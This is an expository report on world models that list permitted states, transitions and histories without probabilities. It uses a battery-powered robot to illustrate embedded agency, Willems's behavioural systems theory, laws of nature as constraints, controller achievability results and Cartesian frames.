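# World models built from permitted states and transitions, without probabilities

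## What the model consists of, and an example used throughout

A world model is a description of a world that an agent, or someone studying the agent, can use to work out what may happen next. Most world models in statistics and artificial intelligence attach probabilities to what may happen. A possibilistic world model instead sorts the states of a world, the steps between them, or whole courses of events into those that can occur and those that can't, without assigning probabilities to them. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point to a long history of such models in control theory, artificial intelligence and the theory of automata. We are interested here in the special case where the agent using the model is part of the world that the model describes.

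### States, transitions and histories

A *state* describes the world at one moment in as much detail as the model allows. Time moves in steps. A *transition relation* is a set of pairs of states. The world can be in state t one step after being in state s exactly when the pair (s, t) is in the set.

Computer scientists describe almost anything that computes in this way. *Computer Science and State Machines* (2016) defines a state machine as a set S of states, a set I of initial states (a subset of S) and a next-state relation N (a subset of S × S, the set of all pairs of states). The machine generates every sequence of states that starts in I and in which each state and the next form a pair in N. Each complete sequence is a *history*, and the set of all permitted histories is the *history set*. *Computation and State Machines* (2016) uses the word "behavior" for a single sequence of steps,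 while control theorists use it for the whole history set.

A lamp can be in one of three states: on, off or burnt out. The bulb can fail only while it is on, and nobody replaces it. "On" can be followed by any of the three states, "off" by "off" or "on", and "burnt out" only by "burnt out". The model consists of these six permitted pairs, out of nine possible ones, and a choice of initial states. It permits a history in which the lamp stays on forever and one in which it fails on the second step. The definition has no separate place for an agent, an input or a choice, so the model includes a person who flips the switch only if the states include that person.

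### One uncertain step, described three ways

When the present state doesn't determine the next one, a modeller can ignore this and write down a single next state, so that the dynamics are an ordinary function from states to states. The modeller can instead write down a probability distribution over next states or, as in a possibilistic model, a set of permitted next states. Baltieri and his co-authors put all three into one mathematical framework, in which the set version assigns to each state a non-empty set of successors. The set is non-empty because something always happens next, even if the state stays the same.

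The versions combine steps differently. With distributions, the chance of going from x to z in two steps is the chance of going from x to y times the chance of going from y to z, summed over all intermediate states y. With sets, z is possible two steps after x if at least one state y can follow x and be followed by z.

The roboticist Steven LaValle gives an example in *Nondeterministic forward projections* (2020). A robot starts at position 0 on a line and is repeatedly commanded to move 2 to the right, but a disturbance adds −1, 0 or 1 to each move. The possible positions are {1, 2, 3} after one move, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} after two, and every integer from k to 3k after k moves. LaValle's *Probabilistic forward projections* (2020) instead gives each disturbance probability 1/3, so after two moves positions 2 to 6 have probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9.

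The distribution makes position 4 three times as likely as position 2, while the set shows only that both are possible. But calculating the distribution requires the figure of 1/3 for each disturbance and the assumption that the second disturbance is independent of the first. Suppose that the disturbance is a wind that picks one of the three values and keeps it all afternoon. Then the robot ends at 2, 4 or 6, with probability 1/3 each, and the distribution above is badly wrong, although each single move still has the probabilities that LaValle gave it. The set {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} is now larger than it needs to be, but it isn't wrong, because it still contains every position the robot can reach.

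Leaving out probabilities is different from assigning equal ones. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, distinguishes a robot that has no idea what nature will do from one that has gathered statistics about it. He says one can assign a uniform distribution when there are no data, but he calls conclusions drawn from it dangerous. If a model lists three possible outcomes, they may be equally likely, one may occur nearly always, or they may have no stable frequencies.

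LaValle calls the set version "nondeterministic". He thinks "possibilistic" is an excellent term but looks too much like "probabilistic". It also already has another technical meaning. In *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, Zadeh (1978) founded a theory in which possibility comes in degrees, so that fitting five people into a small car might be possible to degree 0.7. This report uses "possibilistic" without degrees, in the sense given in Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Possibilistic*, which describes systems whose behaviour includes options without specified probabilities.

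### An agent inside the world it models

Probabilities are useful, so there should be a reason for leaving them out. One reason, which applies to any modeller, is the kind of ignorance LaValle describes. Another concerns the agent's position.

Standard theories of rational choice put the agent outside the thing it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, a character playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no such function to give inputs to, and which action she takes is one more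 fact about that world.

An *embedded agent* is an agent in Emmy's position. Demski and Garrabrant give four characteristics of one: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and its parts are similar to the parts of everything else. These characteristics are connected. For instance, a world much bigger than the agent may contain copies of the agent, which makes it unclear where the agent's output channel is.

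The best-known theory of an Alexei is AIXI, an idealised agent due to Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts with all computable environments and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the program that computes the environment. It discards environments that conflict with what it observes and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every computable environment. AIXI itself is not computable, so it is more powerful than any world it considers. An agent inside a world can't have that advantage. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows how the theory fails without it. If the environment contains another AIXI, the environment isn't computable in the required sense either, so AIXI's hypotheses don't include the true world, and theorems that assume they do no longer apply.

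That assumption, that the prior gives the true environment at least some probability, is called *realizability*. An agent smaller than its world will usually violate it. Emmy can't store even one exact hypothesis about a world bigger than she is, let alone a weighted collection of them. An exact hypothesis would also have to include Emmy herself, which makes the problem worse. *Embedded World-Models*, part of the same project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, concludes that a fully detailed self-model would be as big as the whole agent and so couldn't fit inside the agent's head.

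Bayesian reasoning still limits an agent's prediction loss when realizability fails. We can treat each hypothesis as an expert and its probability as the weight the agent gives that expert. The agent's total logarithmic loss then exceeds that of any given expert by at most the logarithm of 1 over the expert's initial weight. An expert who starts with a weight of 1/1000 can beat the agent by only about 10 bits, however long the two go on predicting. This bound holds even if every expert is wrong, but it guarantees little beyond predictive accuracy. MIRI's text lists what can go wrong without realizability: the posterior can oscillate forever, the probabilities may be uncalibrated, and estimates of averages or of hidden variables may be bad. The existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well all assume realizability.

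A probability measure over the whole world also covers the agent's own actions, which causes a separate problem. An agent usually compares actions by conditioning on each one. If it knows itself well enough to be sure that it won't take action A, then the probability of A is 0, and the probability of any result B given A is 0/0, which is undefined, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. The agent therefore can't evaluate A by conditioning on it, even though it needs to evaluate A in order to reject it.

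None of this proves that probability is the wrong tool. *Embedded Agency* surveys obstacles, and several responses to them are open. One is to use a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*, instead of a single distribution. Another keeps the single distribution but changes the notion of computation by using reflective oracles, a construction by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano. These oracles let agents reason about agents of their own kind, and they avoid paradox by randomising wherever a definite answer would contradict itself. With them, the prior again includes the true environment. But the agents must have unlimited processing power, so they are about as unlike Emmy as AIXI is.

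A transition relation doesn't solve the size problem either. A list of all the permitted transitions of the actual world would be just as impossible to store as a distribution over them, and working out what a relation permits a thousand steps ahead also takes computation. The relation's more modest advantage is that it can be crude and still be true. "This step uses one or two units of charge" may hold whatever the weather, the soil and the state of the motor, and the agent can use it without modeling any of those. A Bayesian can also be crude, by putting a probability on "one unit" and ignoring the rest. But that probability then has to account for everything left out, and it may become false if the weather changes, while the statement about one or two units may still be true.

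### The battery robot

The example used throughout this report is a robot in a world with two places, a dock and a field. A state of this world consists of the robot's location, its charge (a whole number from 0 to 5) and the contents of its memory. The state includes the robot's memory because the robot is part of the world. Similarly, in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) couple an agent to its environment and define a state of the coupled system as a pair, one state of the agent and one of the environment.

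At the dock the robot can stay, which sets its charge to 5, or leave for the field, which uses 1 unit of charge. In the field it can work, which yields one unit of output and uses 1 or 2 units of charge, or return to the dock, which uses 1. Charge can't fall below 0, so a step that would use more than is left takes it to 0. When charge is 0, even at the dock, the robot stops for good, and its place and charge stay the same in every later step.

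Leaving the memory aside, there are 12 combinations of place and charge. Here are the permitted next states from three of them.

| Current state | Permitted next states |
|---|---|
| (dock, 5) | (dock, 5), (field, 4) |
| (field, 4) | (field, 3), (field, 2), (dock, 3) |
| (field, 1) | (field, 0), (dock, 0) |

From (field, 4), working leads to charge 3 or charge 2, and returning leads to the dock with charge 3. In the last row, the robot is in the field with charge 1. Working drains the battery whether it uses 1 or 2 units, and returning gets the robot to the dock with charge 0, when it is too late to recharge, so the robot can't survive whichever act it chooses.

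The model permits 26 of the 144 conceivable transitions among the 12 states. No transition leads into (field, 5), because leaving the dock always uses a unit of charge. The robot can therefore have a full battery in the field only if it starts in that state.

The table doesn't need a column for actions. As long as the robot has charge left, a step from field to field is a work step, and a step from field to dock is a return. The set of next states from (field, 4) therefore reflects both the robot's choice to work or return and something it doesn't control, which is whether work uses 1 or 2 units of charge. The transition relation represents both in the same way, as several pairs with the same first member. The rules also let the memory change in any way. An actual robot runs a program that makes its memory depend on what it has sensed and its actions depend on its memory. Adding such a program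 to the model would remove many of the transitions that the rules alone permit.

The rules don't specify how often work uses 2 units of charge. Suppose a robot always leaves with a full battery, works once, returns and recharges. In one permitted history, every work step uses 1 unit, and the robot cycles through (dock, 5), (field, 4), (field, 3), (dock, 2). In another, every work step uses 2 units, and the cycle is (dock, 5), (field, 4), (field, 2), (dock, 1). If work used 2 units with probability 1/10, independently each time, twenty such steps in a row would have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, and any sensible planner would ignore that possibility. The possibilistic model permits both histories equally. Whether this is too cautious depends on the field. A robot with mud on its wheels may well use 2 units every time, and a planner relying on the 1/10 figure, gathered on dry ground, would then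 ignore what is actually happening.

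## Describing a world by constraints on transitions and on whole histories

The battery robot's transition relation lists the permitted steps, and together with a set of initial states it determines a history set. We can also turn a history set into a relation by listing every pair of states that occur consecutively in at least one history. But converting histories to a relation and back can produce more histories than we started with. A history set can therefore express constraints that a transition relation over the same states can't.

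### Willems's definition of a system

In the late 1970s the control theorist Jan Willems began to define systems directly by their histories. He defined a dynamical system as a triple (T, W, B). T is the time set, the moments at which we describe the system. W is the signal space, the values that the system's variables can take at one moment. B is the behaviour, the set of functions from T to W that the system's laws allow, each of which is a complete history. Every function from T to W is a candidate until we model the system, which means deciding which ones to exclude.

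For the battery robot, T is 0, 1, 2 and so on, W is the set of 12 combinations of place and charge (again ignoring the memory), and B contains the sequences that obey the rules. The definition also covers continuous time, with T as the real line. B might then contain all solutions of a differential equation, or of a differential inclusion, which permits a set of rates of change in each state instead of a single rate.

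Willems's triple does not sort variables into inputs, which somebody sets, and outputs, which respond, as engineers often do at the start. For example, the behaviour of a resistor is the set of all pairs of voltage and current signals that satisfy V = RI at every moment. Whether the voltage drives the current or the current drives the voltage depends on what we connect the resistor to. Willems's definition therefore suits an agent inside a world, such as Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy. She has no well-defined input and output channels, so a definition that required them from the start would be hard to apply to her.

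### Combining constraints and hiding variables

Suppose one person knows the robot's rules, a second knows that it started at the dock with a full battery, and a third knows that it never spends more than three moments in a row in the field. Each person's knowledge defines a set of histories, and the actual history is in all three sets. To combine what they know, we intersect the sets, in any order. This works even though the third person's constraint isn't about single steps, and we can add a controller for the robot as another constraint in the same way. If two constraints are both transition relations over the same states, we can intersect the relations themselves, because a sequence obeys both exactly when both permit each of its steps.

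To hide a variable, we delete it from every history, an operation called projection. A history of the remaining variables is permitted if at least one way of filling in the deleted variable gives a permitted history of all the variables.

For example, we can hide the robot's charge and keep only its place. The hidden charge still limits which sequences of places an observer can see. Once the robot has left the dock, it can't spend five moments in the field and then come back, because by the fifth moment its charge is 0 and it has stopped for good. It can spend four moments there and come back, though it arrives with an empty battery. The transition relation on places alone doesn't rule out any sequence, because it contains all four pairs of places: the robot can stay at the dock, leave it, stay in the field or return.

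### Constraints that conflict

Intersecting a transition relation with further constraints may leave some state with no permitted successor. Thielscher, in *The Logic of Dynamic Systems*, calls such a state inconsistent. Something always happens next, so the world can never be in that state and we have to delete it. That may leave states that led only to it with no successor either.

If we add the constraint that the robot's charge never reaches 0, we remove the states (dock, 0) and (field, 0). Every step from (field, 1) leads to one of those two, so we have to remove (field, 1) as well. Nine of the 12 states remain, and each has a successor, but some of their transitions are gone. From (field, 2), the robot can now only return to the dock. From (field, 3), it can still work, but the work has to use exactly 1 unit, because using 2 would lead to (field, 1).

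A constraint on the future thus lets us infer how much charge a work step uses now. This inference is sound if we added the constraint because we know that the robot survived, because a robot that worked with 3 units left and never ran out must have used only 1. But if we added it because we want the robot to survive, the inference is a mistake, since wanting this doesn't change how much charge the step uses. Intersection works the same way in both cases, so the modeller has to keep track of which constraints are facts.

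In the worst case, the constraints leave no history, as happens if we also say that the robot starts in (field, 1). Every permitted history then ends at the dock, and every one also ends in the field, because there are no counterexamples. The actual world has a history, so at least one of the constraints must be false, but the empty set doesn't show which.

Thielscher's method keeps a conflict between two laws from blocking unrelated predictions. In his example, one agent pushes a door to open it, another pulls it shut at the same moment, and a third lifts one side of a table with a glass of water on it. The law for pushing requires the door to be open at the next moment, and the law for pulling requires it to be shut. Most earlier theories treated such a situation as inconsistent, so they yielded no prediction about the water either. Thielscher permits two next states, one with the door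 open and one with it shut, and the water spills in both. But neither law about the door then holds without exception. That seems fine for a rule of thumb like "pushing opens the door", but less so for a law we believe is exact.

### How leaving out detail adds histories

Hiding a variable can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the weather over the field is either dry or wet and never changes. Work uses 1 unit of charge in dry weather and 2 in wet weather. The robot follows a fixed program: it leaves the dock with a full battery, works once, returns, recharges and starts again. A full state now consists of place, charge and weather. Each full state the robot reaches has exactly one successor, so the world is deterministic. Starting from (dock, 5), it has two histories, one for each kind of weather.

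If we remove the weather from each history, two histories remain, one in which every work step uses 1 unit of charge and one in which every work step uses 2. If we instead remove the weather from the transition relation, the new relation on place and charge has to permit two transitions from (field, 4), to (field, 3) as in dry weather and to (field, 2) as in wet weather. The world is still deterministic, and its description is set-valued only because we left out the weather. This description also permits the robot to use 1 unit on its first outing and 2 on its second, which can't happen in either kind of weather. Over twenty outings, only 2 sequences of charge use are possible, but the relation permits 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

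In general, let f(x) be the state that follows the full state x, and let π(x) be the part of x that we keep. The reduced relation permits y′ after y if there is *some* full state x with π(x) = y and π(f(x)) = y′. Extra histories arise because each step may rely on a different x, with different hidden weather. The relation still permits every real history, because it permits each of that history's steps. It therefore forbids only what is impossible, but it may also permit histories that can't happen. This is why the set calculated for LaValle's robot was too large when the wind was constant.

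The extra histories can reduce the robot's output. Suppose the robot no longer follows its program and can choose its actions, but must get home with some charge left. It leaves with a full battery, works once and finds that it has 3 units of charge left. With the history set, it can conclude that the weather is dry, work again, and return with 1 unit. With the relation, it has to allow for a second work step that uses 2 units, after which the trip home would drain the battery. So it goes back after producing one unit of output instead of two.

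Even history sets can lose information if we hide a variable before combining them. Suppose two robots work in the same field under the same fixed weather, which determines whether they both use 1 unit every time or both use 2. If we hide the weather from each robot's histories separately, each robot's set contains a history of 1s and a history of 2s. Combining the two sets then permits one robot to use 1 unit every time while the other uses 2, which the shared weather rules out. To avoid this, we have to combine the sets before hiding the weather.

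### When a transition relation loses nothing

A transition relation with a set of initial states describes a history set exactly when the set meets two conditions.

1. Whenever two permitted histories pass through the same state, perhaps at different times, the first history up to that state followed by the second from that state on is also a permitted history.
2. If every finite opening of a sequence is also the opening of some permitted history, then the whole sequence is a permitted history.

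Any history set that comes from a relation meets both conditions, because the relation restricts only single steps. To show that the conditions are also sufficient, we take a sequence that starts in an initial state and uses only steps on the list. Some permitted history begins in that state, and some permitted history contains the first step. The two share a state, so by the first condition we can splice them into a permitted history that opens with this step. We can then splice in a history that contains the second step, and so on. Every finite opening of the sequence is therefore the opening of a permitted history, so by the second condition the infinite sequence is also permitted.

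The first condition means, roughly, that the state contains everything about the past that matters for what can come next. Place and charge don't meet this condition when the weather is fixed, because we could splice a history of 1s to a history of 2s at (field, 4) and get a history that can't occur. If the weather can change freely at each step, every mixture of 1s and 2s can occur, and the same relation loses no information. The relation on place and charge is the same in both worlds, so we can't tell from it which one the robot is in.

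When the first condition fails, we can fix it by adding information to the state. We could add either the weather or a record of what the first work step used. The record starts blank, is set to 1 or 2 after that step, and never changes again. With this record in the state, the relation permits only the two real histories. The robot's memory is part of the world's state, so a robot that remembers its first outing already supplies the record.

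The second condition fails for constraints that require something to happen sooner or later. Suppose the robot may stay at the dock for any finite number of steps but not forever. Every finite stay is then the opening of a permitted history, but the infinite stay isn't permitted. A transition relation can't express this, because if it permits the robot to stay for one more step, it permits this at every step, and so permits the infinite stay. Adding a finite record to the state doesn't solve the problem. Adding a counter of the steps left before departure would, but the counter would need to allow arbitrarily large starting values.

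### Is the set of possibilities in the agent or in the world?

In the weather example there were several permitted successors only because the description left something out. Delgrande and Levesque, in *A Formal Account of Nondeterministic and Failed Actions*, think we should regard nondeterminism in general this way. On their account, an agent that flips a coin performs one of two definite actions, flipping heads or flipping tails, and doesn't know which until it looks. Each state of the world has one successor, and the agent considers several only because its awareness and perception are limited.

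Their theory gives each alternative a whole number for how surprising it would be, so it isn't purely possibilistic. In one example, an agent knows that a light is on and toggles the switch twice. It believes that the light is on again, but looks and sees that it is off. It concludes that one of the toggles failed, but it can't tell which. Without the numbers, an agent that allows for failures can only believe, before looking, that the light is either on or off. After looking, it would reach the same conclusion as the first agent, because only two of the four combinations of success and failure leave the light off.

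Delgrande and Levesque raise the objection that the world isn't deterministic if we accept quantum theory, but they defend determinism as a useful approximation for everyday reasoning.

The permitted histories can't show whether the world is deterministic. If a set of histories still contains each of its histories after we cut off the first moment, a deterministic world can produce that set. The hidden state of this world is the whole remaining history, and its only law is that the first item drops off at each step. Someone who sees only the first item will see exactly the histories in the set. This theory is silly because it writes the entire future into the present state, but it shows that every such model is compatible with determinism. Delgrande and Levesque's position therefore makes more sense as advice about modelling. Someone who follows it will look for a hidden cause when work uses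 2 units of charge, and may discover that no history mixes 1s and 2s.

Some philosophers instead treat the set of permitted histories as a feature of the world itself. Adlam (2021), in *Laws of Nature as Constraints*, defines a constraint as a set of "Humean mosaics". A mosaic is a complete distribution of particular facts over space and time, so it is in effect a whole history. If every law is a constraint, the actual mosaic must belong to every law's set. The law F = ma, for example, rules out every history in which something accelerates at a rate other than F/m.

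Adlam prefers constraints on whole histories because physicists take seriously many laws that don't produce each state from the previous one. In the Lagrangian version of classical mechanics, a system takes the path that optimises a quantity calculated over the entire path. A solution to Einstein's equations of general relativity is a whole spacetime. "Every work step uses the same amount of charge" is a simpler constraint on whole histories, and as we have seen, no relation on place and charge can express it.

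Adlam also keeps probabilities out of the permitted set. The principle that no signal travels faster than light singles out a set of mosaics, and in her view it gives no distribution within that set, not even a uniform one. Any probabilities we assign there are our own degrees of belief. To allow for irreducibly chancy laws, her general account lets a law assign probabilities to different constraints. One constraint is drawn for each law, and the world's history must satisfy all of them. Letertre, in *Non-Humean laws of nature without spacetime*, objects that Adlam doesn't explain how the probabilities of different constraints combine. This is a real gap, since two draws could produce constraints that no single history satisfies.

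Adlam offers another treatment of chance that needs no probabilities. If a process has outcome A with probability 0.8, we can replace that probability with the constraint that 80 percent of all the process's occurrences, over the whole of spacetime, have outcome A. If there are only ever ten occurrences and the first eight all have outcome A, the last two can't have outcome A. But with enough occurrences, Adlam says, nobody could locally distinguish the constraint from a probability of 0.8.

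Chen and Goldstein (2021), in *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time*, hold that laws are basic facts that govern the world by constraining what is physically possible. One candidate law is the Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe had low entropy at one end of time. If it is a law, the actual history must fit both this hypothesis and the laws of motion. Chen and Goldstein require the set of possible histories to be non-empty, so the laws of a world can't conflict.

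They also distinguish a law from the set of histories it permits. Many different equations can specify the same set, and so could an infinitely long list. They expect laws to be simple, though, and think that only simple laws explain anything. The distinction also matters for an agent with limited memory, which couldn't store the battery robot's infinitely many permitted histories but could store its rules, since they fit into a paragraph.

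*Can Primitive Laws Explain?* contains an objection to views of this kind. If a law is a basic fact, that gives us no reason to expect it to describe a regularity, so it can't explain why nature is uniform. I think the objection is right about constraints as such. Adlam counts any set of histories as a constraint, and she notes that a set chosen at random would connect distant events in all sorts of ways. Chen and Goldstein get uniformity by also assuming that the laws are simple, which they admit needs its own justification.

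Meacham (2025), in *Constraint Accounts of Laws*, discusses Walter Ott's dilemma about what "constraining" means. If constraining is a form of causing, it is doubtful that laws can do it. If it is something weaker, the view may be no different from the Humean one, on which laws merely summarise what happens. Meacham suggests accepting the weaker notion and pointing out that the same history could occur under different laws. In an example from Adlam, one world has a single law that permits only history A. Another has two laws, one permitting A or B and the other permitting A or C. History A happens in both worlds, but their laws differ. Someone who only wants to know what can happen doesn't need to decide between the two sets of laws, because the laws in each world together permit only A.

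One can place the set in the world and still think that all of an agent's uncertainty is ignorance. Adlam allows for laws so restrictive that only one history satisfies them. Suppose the robot's world has such laws, and in its one history work uses 1 unit on the first outing, 2 on the second, 1 on the third, and so on. Any other history in the robot's model is there only because the robot doesn't know the laws. But this world isn't deterministic in Delgrande and Levesque's sense, which requires each state to fix the next. Even if place and charge are all there is to the world, (field, 4) is followed by (field, 3) on odd outings and by (field, 2) on even ones. A transition relation built from this single history would permit either transition on any outing.

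## Where the agent is in the model

The set of permitted histories doesn't identify any part of the battery robot's world as an agent, although we describe the robot as deciding when to work. The robot driving home and the wind blowing it home could appear as the same sequence of places. To find an agent in a set of histories, we have to add something to the set, and researchers have added quite different things.

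### Two coupled machines

Virgo and colleagues split the world into two machines that exchange signals. They fix a set A of actions and a set S of sensor values, which together form the *interface*. The agent is a *Moore machine* with a set X of states, a function r that maps each state to an action, and a function u that maps a state and a sensor value to the next state. The environment is a *Mealy machine* with a set Y of states and a function e that maps an environment state and an action to the next environment state and a sensor value.

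In each step the agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent updates its state. If the joint state is (x, y) and (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)), the next joint state is (u(x, s), y′). These machines are deterministic, though Virgo and colleagues think it would be straightforward to extend their results to possibilistic ones. The obvious way is to let e give a non-empty set of pairs (y′, s) and permit one joint step for each.

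Suppose the robot's memory is a counter that runs from 1 to 4 and starts again. In memory states 1 and 2 the robot's action is "field", and in 3 and 4 it is "dock". "Field" means leaving if the robot is at the dock and working if it is already in the field, while "dock" means returning or recharging. The robot has no sensors, so S contains a single uninformative value. The environment's states are the 12 combinations of place and charge, which makes 48 joint states. If the robot starts at (dock, 5) with its counter at 1, only six of these ever occur:

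| Counter | Place and charge |
|---|---|
| 1 | (dock, 5) |
| 2 | (field, 4) |
| 3 | (field, 3) or (field, 2) |
| 4 | (dock, 2) or (dock, 1) |

This robot never runs out of charge. But if its counter were at 1 when it was at (field, 4), it would work twice in a row and might drain its battery. Whether it runs out therefore depends on the joint state, not just on its program.

We can also draw the boundary so that the charge belongs to the agent. The agent then has 24 states and the environment has two, dock and field. The environment now sends signals such as "recharge", "minus 1" and "minus 2", and an agent with no charge left sends a third action, "nothing". The 48 joint states and the transitions between them do not change. A robot that keeps its charge above 0 is regulating its environment if the battery is outside the agent, as a thermostat does, and regulating itself if the battery is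 inside, as an animal does with its body temperature. Virgo and colleagues cover both cases by specifying the desired states as a set of joint states. They then prove that an agent that stays within such a set can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment.

Any way of writing the world's states as pairs gives us two machines if the interface is wide enough. We let the agent's action be its entire current state and its sensor value be its entire next state. The function e then determines the whole transition, u just copies what it receives, and together they reproduce whatever transition relation we started with. So we learn very little about a world from the fact that we can divide it into an agent and an environment. We learn more if the interface can be narrow, as it is for the counting robot, which sends one of two signals and receives no information in return.

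### The agent as a constraint

Control theorists who follow Willems don't need the agent to be a machine. *The canonical controllers and regular interconnection* (Julius, Willems and colleagues, 2005) divides a system's variables into the control variables c, which a controller is attached to, and the variables w that we want to control. The uncontrolled system, called the *plant*, is a set of pairs of histories (w, c). A controller is a set of permitted histories of c. The controlled behaviour is the set of histories w that the plant pairs with at least one c the controller permits. We get it by intersecting the plant with the controller and then hiding c, the two operations from the previous section.

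A controller in this sense doesn't have to sense or decide anything. Julius and his co-authors' examples include dampers, heat fins and acoustic insulation.

For the robot, let w be its place and charge and c its sequence of actions. The counting program permits only one c: field, field, dock, dock, repeated forever. If the robot starts at (dock, 5), the controlled behaviour contains all histories in which it goes out, works once, returns and recharges, with each work step using either 1 or 2 units. The program rules out every other route, but it can't rule out the histories in which work uses 2 units.

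This raises the question of which sets of histories a controller can achieve. Willems and Harry Trentelman answered it in 2002 for linear systems, in which sums and multiples of permitted histories are also permitted. Steentjes, Lazar and Van den Hof (2022), in *On a Canonical Distributed Controller in the Behavioral Framework*, restate the result. Let P be the set of all w that the plant permits with any c, and let N be the *hidden behaviour*, the set of all w that it permits when c is 0 throughout. Then a linear controller can achieve a linear set K exactly when

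N ⊆ K ⊆ P.

K has to be inside P because a controller can only remove histories. K also has to contain N, the set of histories the plant can produce with c = 0, because a linear controller always permits c = 0.

No other condition is needed. Take the controller that permits every c that the plant pairs with some history in K. This controller lets through all of K. Now suppose it lets through a history w. Then the plant permits both (w, c) and (v, c) for some c and some v in K. By linearity it also permits (w − v, 0), so w − v is in N and therefore in K. Since v and w − v are both in K, their sum w is too.

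For example, suppose a cart's position p changes at each step by the push a controller gives it, while another quantity q doubles at each step. If the controller is attached only to the push, N contains every history in which p stays constant, at any value, while q doubles. No linear controller can then bring the cart to 0 from every starting position, because it has no access to p. If we also attach the controller to a reading of p, then c = 0 implies p = 0, and the controller can bring the cart to 0. It cannot affect q in either case.

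The theorem shows how much an agent can do, however clever it is, if all we know about it is which variables it touches. *Stability, Contraction, and Controllers for Affine Systems* (Wieringa, Padoan and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit. A controller can make all histories converge to the same constant history only if any two histories with the same control variables converge anyway.

The paper also extends the theorem to affine systems, which are linear systems shifted by a constant. A battery that loses one unit at every step is affine but not linear, because a charge that is always 0 breaks the rule. The upper bound P stays the same. For the lower bound, we take any one history in K and add each difference between two permitted histories that share the same c. Every result must be in K.

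### Reachable behaviour without linearity

The battery robot isn't affine either, because its charge stops at 0. *Achievable behavior of general systems* (van der Schaft) develops a version of the theorem for arbitrary sets, and *Achievable behavior by composition* (van der Schaft and Julius, 2002) applies it to automata. A controller can achieve a set K if the plant permits every history in K and if, whenever two histories can occur with the same c and one is in K, the other is in K too. The second condition is not always necessary, as one step of the robot's operation shows.

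Suppose the robot is at (field, 4) and we want it to have 3 units of charge after the next step. Working leads to 3 or 2 units, and returning leads to 3. The condition fails because working can lead to both a charge we want and one we don't, but a controller that permits only returning achieves exactly what we want. Van der Schaft and Julius give an abstract counterexample with the same three pairs.

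Julius and his co-authors compare two general recipes for a controller. The first, used in the proof above, permits an action sequence if *some* history that can result from it is desired. The second permits it only if *all* the histories that can result are desired. In the example, the "some" recipe permits both actions, so the charge can fall to 2, while the "all" recipe permits only returning. Julius and his co-authors prove that for any plant, linear or not, the "all" recipe achieves the largest set of histories that any controller can achieve inside the desired set. If a robot starts at (dock, 5) and must never reach charge 0, the "all" recipe permits the counting robot's cycle but never two work steps between recharges.

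Hidden behaviour also limits what a controller can do in a model without probabilities. Van der Schaft and Julius describe a car on a grid of streets, with road signs only at crossings where both coordinates are even. Even the strictest signs can't stop the car from driving straight along the bottom street, because that street has no signs.

These limits disappear if we attach the controller to every variable, but the model then allows controllers that no device could implement. Julius and his co-authors take a plant with the equation w″ = w, whose solutions are combinations of a growing exponential and a shrinking one. Intersecting it with the controller w′ = −w leaves only the shrinking solutions, so the unstable plant now seems stable. But the plant's past fixes its whole future, so no device could remove the growing solutions once they had started. Wieringa and colleagues give an even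 simpler example, a controller that requires all variables to be 0, which "stabilises" every linear system.

Control theorists exclude such cases by requiring the connection to be *regular*. Wieringa and colleagues define this by counting inputs, which are the variables that a system leaves free. The connected system must have as many inputs as the plant had, minus the number of outputs that the controller supplies. The plant w″ = w has no inputs and its controller supplies one output, so the connected system would need −1 inputs. According to Julius and colleagues, a controller for a linear system is regular exactly when we could build it as a device that turns the plant's outputs into the plant's inputs. So although Willems left inputs and outputs out of his definition of a system, we need them to decide whether an agent could impose a constraint. The battery robot can't impose "the charge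 never reaches 0", because that constraint sometimes fixes how much charge work uses, which isn't up to the robot.

### Options and environments

Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames starts from the choices available to an agent. A *Cartesian frame* over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives a world in W for each pair of an option from A and one from E. If the worlds are whole histories, the agent's options are complete plans.

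We return to the world with fixed weather, where work uses twice as much charge in the wet. The robot starts at the dock with a full battery. Here is a frame for one outing. The worlds also include the weather, so the six cells are six different worlds.

| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | no output, home with 5 | no output, home with 5 |
| Work once | 1 output, home with 2 | 1 output, home with 1 |
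| Work twice | 2 outputs, home with 1 | 2 outputs, stranded |

An agent can *ensure* a property if at least one row contains only worlds with that property. It can *prevent* a property if at least one row contains no worlds with it, and it *controls* a property if it can do both. The robot can ensure two units of output by working twice and prevent them by staying, so it controls whether it produces two units. It can ensure that it gets home by staying or by working once, but it can't prevent this, since even working twice gets it home in dry weather. So it doesn't control whether it gets home. It can't ensure that it both produces two units and gets home, because no row contains only worlds where both happen.

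Garrabrant defines observation in terms of choice too. An agent *observes* a property if, for any two options a and b, it also has an option with the same result as a in worlds with the property and the same result as b in worlds without it. In the table, the robot doesn't observe whether the weather is dry. It would need an option like "work twice if dry, stay if wet", but it can only find out about the weather by working. Once it has committed to working at least once, we can add the options "work again only if dry" and "work again only if wet", and it then observes the weather. The definition requires the second option even though it strands the robot in wet weather.

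If there is at least one environment, no agent can both control and observe the same property. Suppose an agent controls a property. Then in any given environment, some option a leads to a world without the property and some option b leads to a world with it. If the agent also observed the property, it would have an option that copies a in worlds with the property and b in worlds without it. In that environment, this option can't lead to a world with the property, because its result would then be the same as a's, which lacks the property. It can't lead to a world without the property either, because its result would then be the same as b's, which has it. Garrabrant sees a hint of time in this, because what an agent can observe has to be settled before what it can still control, although the frame itself contains no time.

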